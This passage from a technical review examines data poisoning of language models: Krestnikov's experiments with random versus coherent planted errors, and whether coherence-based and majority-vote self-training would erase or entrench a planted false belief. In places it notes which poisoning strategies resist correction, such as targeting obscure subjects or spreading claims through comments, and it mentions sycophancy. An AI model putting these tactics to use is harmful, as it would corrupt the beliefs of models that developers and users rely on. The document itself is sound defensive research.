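Krestnikov's main collections each contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared with one correct and one wrong solution, both written out step by step. In the random version, a step in the wrong solution contained an arbitrary mistake, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the coherent version, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. "Coherent" here means only that the problem determines the wrong answer. The coherent stories that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues planted also had invented consequences to support them.

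The usual test, pair accuracy, counts how often a model prefers the correct solution to one particular wrong one. In the worked example, a model that merely copied the frequencies in its data would compare 1/2 with 1/32 and pass every time. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, 12 per problem on average, and calculated

correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution)).

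A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. The table gives percentages averaged over four training runs.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

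Only the largest model favoured the correct solutions over random errors, and its margin was nine points, not the 37 that pair accuracy suggests. In a second collection, built differently, the correct share was 50.2% (about chance) in the smallest model, 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million.

Small models spread probability over solutions that never appeared in their training data, so the very low shares in the first collection do not show a bias toward falsehoods. Even on related problems with no wrong answers, the correct answer's share was only 64.1% for a 3.5-million-parameter model, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

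No model favoured the correct solutions over coherent errors. The correct solutions got the higher probability slightly less than half the time, mainly because the false ones were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7 to 49.3%.

Models trained with random errors also did better when they wrote answers to new problems. At 86 million parameters, they solved 52.8%, compared with 35.5% for models trained with coherent errors. Part of this gap would appear even if the models had no preference for the truth, because random errors split their probability among many wrong answers.

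Correct solutions kept an advantage even when random errors outnumbered them four to one. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would have been correct 20% of the time, but the 86-million-parameter model was correct 36% of the time. A coherent wrong rule, however, gained quickly as it became more common. The smallest models preferred it in 72% of comparisons when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

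### Where the compression account fails

If compression explained these results, models should resist a complicated false rule more than a simple one. Krestnikov tested this with a rule that added a number from a fixed table to the true product of two numbers. The largest model did not resist the rule more as the table grew from 1 entry to 4, 16 and 64; its correct share went from 55.6% to 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%.

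The first of these figures is also an exception to the main result. A rule that always adds the same number is about as simple as a false rule can be, yet models of every size favoured the correct answer. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

Another experiment gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Using two false rules instead of one raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%. An earlier version of the paper presented this increase as its main evidence for the compression account, but the latest version withdraws that claim because the correct share stayed at 48%. Despite the paper's title, compression is now only the motivation for the experiments, and the remaining result is that models did not filter out most false rules they could learn.

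### When a learnable pattern selects the false answer

A later experiment varied how predictable the errors were but scored them against the same list of about 17 wrong answers per problem. In the main version, the false answer was the true product plus one of ten fixed numbers, selected by the last digit of a number in the problem, which is a pattern a model could learn. In harder versions, the choice depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, or on the sum of all the numbers in the problem. The table shows the results for a 474-million-parameter model on problems outside its training data.

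| What selected the false answer | Correct share against all listed wrong answers | Correct share against the selected answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9 | — |
| Sum of all the numbers | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Last digits of three numbers | 48.8 | 91.6 |
| Last digits of two numbers | 49.2 | 88.6 |
| Last digit of one number | 43.4 | 65.1 |

The correct answer lost its advantage when the model could predict which false answer would appear. This difference between randomly chosen false answers and those that followed the one-digit pattern held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

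Even with the easiest pattern, the correct answer was more probable than the selected false one. Very roughly, the correct answer had 43% of the probability, the selected false answer 24%, and the other wrong answers the remaining third. The 65% in the last column may mean only that the model had partly learned the pattern, not that it preferred the truth. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would score 50%, while one that had not learned it at all would spread its false answers over the ten possibilities and score about 91%, even with no preference for truth.

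The fall to 43% is also ambiguous, because the model may have shifted towards the false answers or become less confident in its arithmetic. Krestnikov had deleted the models and could not check which.

No model learned the pattern based on the sum of all the numbers, although it was perfectly regular. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that whether data look random or structured depends on the observer's computing power. Errors that are scattered for a small model may therefore be coherent for a larger one.

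### Random and systematic errors in other kinds of training

An exact formula exists for a much simpler case. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) considers a linear model with d coefficients that learns from n labels supplied by a flawed teacher. Its expected error is

δᵀΣδ + τ²d / (n − d − 1),

where δ is the teacher's systematic error in the coefficients, Σ describes how the inputs vary, and τ² is the variance of the teacher's random mistakes. With ten coefficients and a variance of 1, the random part is 0.1 for 111 examples and 0.001 for 10,011. The systematic part stays the same however many examples there are.

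In reinforcement learning, too, random errors tend to do less harm than systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic grading and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the grader reversed its verdict on 40% of the training questions. With correct grading, the model reached 76%. In another, a grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing a certain keyword, and the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under correct grading. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes that a grader's overall error rate predicts such outcomes poorly. Systematic errors are more dangerous here than in pretraining, because the model can produce the rewarded error more and more often.

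### Whether planted claims behave like the false rule

An organised campaign resembles the coherent condition because it repeats one answer. Suppose 1,000 pages give a mountain's true height. If 1,000 others each give a different wrong height, the true one is still by far the most common, but if they all give the same wrong height, the two heights are equally common. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports a similar tie in existing models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on two conflicting answers to the same question, the models assigned them nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41.

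Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, changing the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in only 46 to 49% of comparisons. But these paragraphs were their only training data, so there was no other text that could favour the real names.

The exact measurements all come from artificial mathematics, where a program can list every possible error, which is rarely possible for ordinary text. The model behind the 59.0% figure is about one-eightieth the size of the largest model in which Zhang and colleagues planted false comparisons. The billion-parameter models showed the same contrast, but they trained only briefly, with two runs of each setup. An older design with 413 million parameters reached 51.2% against random errors, so the preference for correct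 answers may depend partly on the architecture.

Unlike these collections, real training data usually contain only a small minority of planted text. This should help models learn the truth, since they seem less likely to learn a coherent error when it is rarer. But the effect probably depends on how much of the text about the subject is planted. A campaign that supplies 0.001% of all the training data could still supply most of what a model reads about an obscure company.

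Training may also resist a planted claim because it conflicts with true facts on related subjects. A model that believes California is larger than Texas will be worse at predicting lists of states by area, unless it stores exceptions for them. An invented detail about an obscure company conflicts with almost nothing. Consistent with this, Slocum and colleagues found that claims contradicting basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. However, the experiment with longer false rules gives reason to doubt that the number of extra bits predicts how strongly training resists a claim.

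Krestnikov tested the effect of contradiction by adding checks from other areas of mathematics to the problems with coherent errors. With the checks, the smallest models preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2%. For models with 86 million parameters, the figure rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. These results are only weak evidence that contradiction helps models reject coherent errors, because they use pair accuracy, which can exaggerate a preference.

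A model may also learn to associate false claims with certain kinds of pages. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict, although such labels are only a rough stand-in for false claims. The paper also studied small artificial models trained on text where true statements appear together. These models first stored individual facts and later learned to separate true contexts from false ones.

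A model that can do this might learn a campaign's claim as something that appears on certain sites, without repeating it in other contexts. In the worked example, a recognisable source would save the bit needed to specify whether an answer is right or wrong. An attacker could weaken this protection by spreading the claim through comments on ordinary pages. Models also do not always use such cues, as Slocum and colleagues found with documents labelled as false.

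## Choosing labels by their coherence with one another

Conflict with a model's other knowledge is one of the few possible signs that a planted claim is false, but pretraining never has the model compare its answers with one another. A developer can do this afterwards by having the model answer many related questions and keeping the set of answers that fit together best. Nobody has to supply correct answers, so the method is attractive for questions that people cannot answer reliably. However, the model's own probabilities determine how well answers fit together, and planted text may have changed those probabilities.

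### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). Majority voting compares repeated answers to one question, whereas ICM compares answers to different questions. It starts with a list of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and labels each one true or false. The score of a set of labels D is

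U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels) − I(D).

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to that label given the other claims and their labels. The sum, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability, is high if each label is easy to predict from the other labeled claims. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that break a simple rule of logic, for example by marking two different answers to the same problem as true. The constant α, which they set between 20 and 50, controls the balance between mutual predictability and I(D).

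With thousands of claims, there are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. ICM therefore builds up a good set step by step:

1. Label about eight claims at random.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model rates most probable given all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the permitted combinations for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
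4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat until the claims have labels, then fine-tune the model on them.

Occasionally accepting a worse set of labels helps the search escape from a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search needs two to four steps per claim.

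The main version of ICM starts from random labels because starting from the model's own answers to every claim often trapped the search. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately because later steps corrected the mistakes. A planted belief would therefore affect ICM mainly through P, which the search uses at every step. The same steps could also overwrite a few correct starting labels that contradict the belief.

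### Results compared with correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. The model judged whether worked solutions to school mathematics problems were correct (GSM8K), whether answers to questions about popular misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from different sources. The table shows the percentage of test items these models judged correctly.

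| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (correct labels) | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (correct labels) | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Blog authors | 80.5 (correct labels) | 79.7 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one person's judgment per item) | 68.0 | 65.2 |

Without labelled examples, the pretrained models had done little better than chance on the first two tasks and Alpaca. ICM did almost as well as correct labels, and on Alpaca it beat ordinary human labels. The researchers thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with the correct labels removed from the files, and one of them reproduced it with separate code and a different model.

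The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because ICM found mostly true labels even though web text repeats popular misconceptions many times. But the web also contains many pages that correct well-known misconceptions, so a model can learn both the mistake and the correction. When an attacker plants a false claim about an obscure company, the model has no such corrections to learn from.

In another experiment, the researchers randomly reversed enough correct labels to match the accuracy of the ICM labels. Models that used the ICM labels did substantially better than those that used the randomly altered ones, perhaps because the ICM labels agreed more closely with what the model already treated as correct. If so, the model would have made many of the mistakes in the ICM labels anyway. Such mistakes would be less disruptive on average, but training on them would also confirm a planted belief.

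ICM cannot recover a concept that the model lacks. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better, ICM did no better than guessing. It would presumably also fail to recover a fact that the model never learned or that planted text had thoroughly displaced.

The researchers also helped train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, using a faster version of ICM that does start from the model's own labels. It divides the data into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one group, and uses that copy to relabel the group left out. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to match. The researchers used the labels on 5,000 pairs of replies to train a reward model, which scored the assistant's answers during reinforcement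 learning. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

Resolving contradictions by keeping the most confident label is risky if the model holds a false belief as firmly as the most heavily poisoned models in *Layer of Truth* did. The method would then keep the false label over almost any true one that contradicted it.

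### Deductive Closure Training

An earlier method checks a claim against its consequences. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had a model write a statement, then others that would follow from it or contradict it. The model estimated how likely each statement was to be true. A program multiplied these estimates for every possible combination of true and false, discarded the inconsistent combinations and kept the most probable of the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the result.

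Suppose the model gives a statement a 60% chance of being true, one of its consequences 20%, and a statement that contradicts it 90%. If the original statement is true, the consequence must be true and the contradicting statement false, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the original statement is false, the consequence can be false and the contradicting statement true, which are their more likely values, and this gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The second product is larger, so the method labels the original statement false, even though the model assigned it a probability above 50%.

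This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a test of factual claims about people, places and things from 71.7% to 83.5% without any outside labels. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached only 77.5%.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method makes a correct answer more likely under two conditions. First, the model's answers to related questions must be correct with probability at least p. Second, seeing a correct related answer must multiply the chance of a correct answer to the new question by at least 1/p on average. If p is 0.8, the required factor is 1.25, so a 40% chance would have to rise to at least 50%. If planted text has reduced p to 0.1, the required factor is 10, which is impossible for any question that the model already answers correctly more than 10% of the time. The proof then no longer applies, though the method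 might still help.

### Coherence as a sum of log probabilities

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a general theory of such methods. They define the coherence χ of a set of answers a₁ to aₙ by taking the questions one at a time and giving the model all the earlier answers:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean greater coherence. The order of the questions can affect the sum in a real model, though it wouldn't in an ideal one. ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly because it conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

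A set of answers takes about −χ bits to encode with the data compression described in the previous section, so the most coherent set is the one that the pretrained model encodes in the fewest bits.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the answers the model would give one at a time. In an example by Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and four combinations of other sauces account for 17.5% each. Mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% compared with 30%, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of −1.7 compared with −2.5 for each of the others. Searching for coherence can therefore replace the most likely individual answer, which helps if that answer is wrong but does harm if it is right.

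Qiu and colleagues find coherent sets of answers by repeatedly erasing one answer and having the model write a new one while it can see the rest. They show that a debate between two copies of a model is a special case of this method with only two questions, why a claim is right and why it is wrong. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a faster variant that replaces many answers at once raised accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 24.9% to 35.6% in 40 rounds. Accuracy usually peaked about halfway through and then fell. The process was unstable until the researchers drew half of the new answers as if from the first round.

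### How poisoning can reverse the choice

For example, the planted claim that California is larger than Texas bears on three linked questions: which state is larger, how large Texas is, and how large California is. The probabilities in this table are invented. Each one assumes the earlier answers in its row, so multiplying across a row gives the probability of the whole set of answers.

| Model and answers | Larger state | Area of Texas | Area of California | Whole set | Coherence |
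|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, true answers | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Clean model, false answers | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −5.6 |
| Poisoned model, true answers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −3.3 |
| Poisoned model, false answers | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.3 |

In the clean model, the true set is 25 times as probable as the false one, so selecting for coherence would remove the occasional false answer. In the poisoned model, the false set is four times as probable as the true one, so the same procedure would select the false set. The poisoned model would have given all three false answers only 40% of the time, but the selected training data would contain only those answers, so training on it would amplify the belief.

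The outcome depends on how far the planted text changed the related answers. Suppose the poisoned model assigns a probability of 0.7 to California being larger but still usually gives the correct areas for the two states. The false answer combined with the true areas might then have a probability of 0.25, the fully true set 0.125 and the fully false set 0.035. The first set would score as the most coherent, even though it contradicts itself. If the developer adds a rule that the larger state must have the larger area, that set is excluded and the fully true set scores highest.

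Coherence could repair a shallow belief if the developer asks the right related questions and the method detects the contradiction. The rules that Wen and colleagues used were too general to connect a state's rank with its area, so detecting the contradiction would depend on mutual predictability. A deep belief is harder to repair. Slocum and colleagues planted theirs with tens of thousands of documents that described the consequences of a false claim, and such documents would make a set of false labels coherent.

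### What the accuracy bound guarantees

Qiu and colleagues also prove a lower limit on accuracy. It applies when a developer has correct labels for N randomly drawn questions and chooses the set of answers that best combines agreement with those labels and high coherence. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy over all the questions is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2χ* + log₂ e.

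Here χ* is the coherence of the true answers under the pretrained model. The guaranteed accuracy rises with the probability the model assigns to those answers.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 questions and 5,000 labels, δ is 0.05, and the model gives every true answer a probability of 0.99. Then χ* is about −145, and the guaranteed accuracy is 66%. If an attacker reduces the probability of the true answer to 0.01 for ten of the questions, χ* falls to about −211 and the guaranteed accuracy to 59%. But the guarantee concerns average accuracy, and a set of answers that gets only the ten targeted questions wrong is 99.9% accurate, well above the guaranteed level both before and after the attack.

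ICM uses no correct labels. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model can take their place because of what it learned from its training data. They offer only a heuristic argument for this conjecture, so the bound does not directly cover ICM. In a further theorem, the preferred pretrained model is the one that best approximates the distribution that generated the data. They caution that this result, too, concerns a worst-case limit and does not show that coherence works better in practice than other methods.

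The theorem defines accuracy as agreement with answers drawn from the data-generating distribution, and poisoning makes this definition ambiguous. If that distribution includes the planted text, repeating the planted claim counts as accurate. If it includes only true answers, a model trained on poisoned text may approximate it badly on the subject the attacker chose.

### The "coherent but false" objection

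One objection is that the most coherent set of answers could be a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that the search starts from what the pretrained model learned from its training data. Most false but coherent sets contradict that data, so they begin with much lower coherence. Models that reason better should also find contradictions that are not obvious from the data, and agents trained by reinforcement learning also get feedback from their environment.

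The researchers leave open whether all this is enough to identify the best set of answers, but they argue that it greatly narrows the search. They also argue from history that false ideologies nearly always come to light when they conflict with something new. Their example is the moral defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights.

They also say that the model need not be right about every question, but that the method could fail if the true set of answers is no more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. The bound then guarantees nothing, and the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. To avoid this, they suggest keeping the original pretrained model as the standard while training for new abilities, or using a smaller, well-understood model as the standard for a larger one.

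This is a good reply for ordinary mistakes, but much of it assumes that the pretraining data are mostly right about the subject. When an attacker has poisoned those data, the correction has to come from the same data as the error. The reply is still persuasive for claims that contradict basic knowledge, but not very persuasive for claims about an invented event or an obscure company.

Better reasoning might help eventually, although extra reasoning did not consistently weaken planted beliefs in the model that Slocum and colleagues tested. Feedback from the world and new observations can expose a falsehood, but they bring in information from outside the model. A smaller model would help only if its training data did not contain the same planted text.

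The condition about the average set is also too weak to rule out a false result. In the poisoned model above, the true set takes 3.3 bits and the false set 1.3. If the remaining probability of 0.5 is spread evenly over 50 other sets, each of them takes 6.6 bits, and a set drawn from the model takes about 4.2 bits on average. The true set is then more coherent than average, so the condition holds, but the false set is still the most coherent.

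Qiu and colleagues found some evidence that coherence can expose falsehoods. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write both honest and deceptive solutions to applied mathematics problems, where the deceptive ones were wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it read them one at a time. But when it read related solutions together, the honest ones helped it predict one another more than the deceptive ones did. They conclude that making answers plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful.

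That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. GPT-5 was told to be wrong and convincing, so there is no reason to expect its errors to follow a shared false principle. They may have been closer to scattered errors than to a planned falsehood. Slocum and colleagues used documents that were false but consistent with one another, and Krestnikov's models did not favour correct solutions over most wrong solutions that followed a single rule.

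Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that coherence can also spread an unwanted pattern. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, then rewrite its answers over 2,048 rounds while seeing the others. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis sounded like spiritual advice. The researchers say that they chose a particularly clear case and that two other setups gave less consistent results. The experiment measured style, so it is only weak evidence that a false claim would spread in the same way.

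Qiu and colleagues found that coherence matched a public ranking of chatbots better when they measured it with larger base models, but not with larger chat models. Wen and colleagues also used pretrained models without post-training. But Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences were stronger before clean fine-tuning than after it. A developer who measures coherence with a base model may therefore be using the version of the model that the planted text affects most.

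### When another feature is more prominent than truth

No known experiment applies ICM to a model with a planted belief. The closest evidence comes from Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who tested in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* whether methods that use no correct labels find truth or some other pattern in the data. They replaced ICM with a procedure that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples, reads its own labels and relabels the examples, over several rounds. Earlier work had found this procedure's labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested truth probes, but not fine-tuning.

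In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compared a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned a professor's answer that matched one of the two solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a different grammatical tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion was a more prominent feature to the model.

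The methods also failed on real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels from every method except some combinations of many probes matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In a similar test with online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The procedure that stood in for ICM was the exception, so it does not always follow the most prominent feature.

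In both cases, the labels can be consistent with one another but measure the wrong property. A planted claim could cause the same kind of failure if, for example, a model learned to associate a company's name with praise and then labelled every favourable statement about the company as true.

Another test resembles the search for a few planted documents in a large clean collection. Canavan and colleagues gave the methods sequences of computer commands, of which 99 or 100% were harmless, and then tested whether they ranked malicious sequences as more suspicious than harmless ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Only a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller model.

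High confidence did not reliably show that a label was meaningful. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no objectively correct label. Some methods separated correct from incorrect mathematics answers well, but all of them were about as confident about the political statements as about the mathematics. A developer who kept only the confident labels would therefore have kept many for political statements.

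Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They combined up to 256 probes, hoping that at least some would track truth. They also added labelled examples from a much easier task, again comparisons of numbers, to steer the method towards truth and away from other features. Each remedy helped in some tests, as did using both, but neither remedy was reliable, alone or combined with the other.

Planted beliefs may be even harder to correct in this way. A model that follows a professor's hint may still represent the right answer in its activations, where one of many probes could find it. Slocum and colleagues found that a probe often labelled deeply planted claims as true, so the model may no longer represent the right answer for those claims. Labelled comparisons of numbers could teach a method what "true" means in general, but they contain no information about a particular planted claim.

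### The case for training on self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models to be consistent across related questions. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss important failures. For example, a model may show sycophancy by agreeing with one user that a policy works and with another that it does not. Each answer may look reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the two.

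Their proposal is to add a function φ that scores several questions and answers together. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. With L as an ordinary training objective that measures performance on separate answers, the combined goal is to maximise

L + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)].

Here the x's are questions, the y's are the model's answers, E is the average over those answers, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. For sycophancy, φ would penalise an answer that changes with the user's opinion. For factual knowledge, it would penalise a model that accepts both a new fact and statements that contradict it.

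Choosing labels by coherence can be practical because it is often easier to tell whether two answers conflict than which one is right, and a language model can check many pairs automatically. The same framework covers paraphrases, translations and a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. Pres and colleagues also point out that unexplained inconsistency makes models hard to trust or audit, even when they are usually right. For planted beliefs, a search for conflicting answers could at least show a developer which subjects to investigate.

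But a consistency score does not depend on which answer is true. The paper unintentionally illustrates this with an example in which a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and should then reject statements that conflict with this. Japan has actually had four emperors since Meiji, so training the model to apply the false claim consistently would spread the mistake to related answers.

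This matters most for beliefs that a model only partly holds, such as the false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu's models stated but often did not act on. Consistency training would push a model's statements and decisions towards agreement without determining which should change. If the false answer were stronger than the true one, training could turn a shallow belief into one that affects decisions.

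Pres and colleagues accept that consistency is not enough by itself. A model could score well by giving cautious, empty answers that never conflict, so they recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. Teaching a model to report its confidence accurately also requires outside information about which answers were right. They also note that consistency training can make an existing fault worse. Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that it can amplify sycophancy in models given a known flaw for study.

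## Training on the majority answer

Majority voting is a simpler way to choose pseudo-labels than coherence. If training rewards the model for matching its own most common answer to a question, its answers will usually agree more in the next round. When the most common answer comes from a planted claim, this training can strengthen the claim without any new false text entering the data.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

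Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model trains on the questions it will be tested on, but without their answers. In the main experiments, each round had four steps:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final results and takes the most common one as the label.
3. The program picks 32 of the answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
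4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

The method is popular because it can raise scores substantially. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen2.5 family improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On MATH-500 it did almost as well as a model trained with the correct answers. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

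The trained models were also more accurate than the original models' majority answers. A smaller model's average accuracy on AMC, another competition set, ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. The majority answers must therefore have improved during training, probably because practice on some problems helped with others.

### How the leading answer takes over

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one planted and one true, and comes up many times in a dataset. Each time, the model answers it five times and the majority becomes the label. The next model gives each answer as often as it appeared among the labels. If the model gives the planted answer with probability p, the share of labels that carry it is

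p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²,

which is the chance of getting five, four or three planted answers out of five.

| Planted answer at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |

Voting entrenches a planted error if the model already makes it more than half the time when the loop begins, and removes it if the model makes it less often than that. If the correct and planted answers start out nearly tied, planted text that shifts the model by only a few percentage points can decide which one the model ends up giving.

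The example assumes that the samples are independent, the next model reproduces the labels exactly and no other training affects the question. It also allows only two answers. If there are more, a planted answer can be the most common with far less than half of the samples, such as 30% when the true answer has 25% and the rest are spread over many others.

Reinforcement learning pushes harder towards the leading answer than this kind of imitation does. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated the effect of training fully on one round of votes. If the leading answer has probability p, its new probability is

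p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β). With β set to 1 for illustration, an answer at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97%. Real training moves only part of this distance in each round. But He and colleagues proved that the leading answer's probability still approaches 100% if every update raises it and the same answer keeps winning the vote. The proof applies equally to true and false answers.

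Taking more samples does not help against a planted answer that leads. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of wrong labels. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a limited number of samples picks a different winner. With two possible answers, the chance of a wrong label is

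B + (1 − 2B)V.

In the example above, a planted answer at 60% gives B = 1 and, with five samples, V = 0.32, so 68% of the labels are wrong. With 65 samples, V falls to about 0.05 and 95% of the labels are wrong. In general, V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of samples and ρ is the chance that a single sample is right. More samples therefore make the label more likely to match the answer the model already prefers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong preference is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

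The earlier experiments differ in how often the model gave the planted answer. Chauhan and colleagues used fine-tuning to strongly plant a misreading of "at most", which appeared in about 92% of samples, so it would win almost every vote. Zhang and colleagues planted comparisons in pretraining data, but these reversed the model's preference in only a minority of cases, and voting would tend to remove the planted answer in the rest. The risk is greater for obscure subjects, because the true answer may have little support to begin with.

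### Why wrong labels can still produce correct rewards

When Zuo and colleagues checked TTRL's labels on the 2024 AIME, only 37% were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards matched those the correct answers would have given. Most samples were wrong, but in different ways, so they did not match the wrong label and correctly received no reward.

If two of ten samples give the same wrong answer, one gives the true answer and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, the label is wrong. The two matching samples wrongly get a reward and the true one wrongly gets none, but the other seven correctly get none. If instead eight samples give a planted answer and two give the true one, the label and all ten rewards are wrong. Whenever the label is wrong, the share of wrong rewards equals the share of samples that match the label plus the share that give the true answer. The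 protection that Zuo and colleagues found depends on errors being scattered, whereas a successful planted claim concentrates them on one answer.

Even with scattered errors, counting correct rewards can make the training signal look better than it is. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that the usual algorithm scales rewards within each group of samples. If a share f of the samples matches the label, each matching sample gets a push of

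√((1 − f) / f).

The push is 2 when 20% of the samples match the majority answer and 0.5 when 80% do, so a weak majority that is wrong can move the model quickly. If every sample matches, the push is zero. Voting would therefore neither strengthen nor weaken a planted answer that the model always gives.

### What happens to individual questions

Studies from 2026 measured how often the majority answer is wrong in practice and how training on that answer then affects the model. They looked at ordinary errors, mostly in mathematics. None planted a false belief, so applying their results to planted beliefs is an inference.

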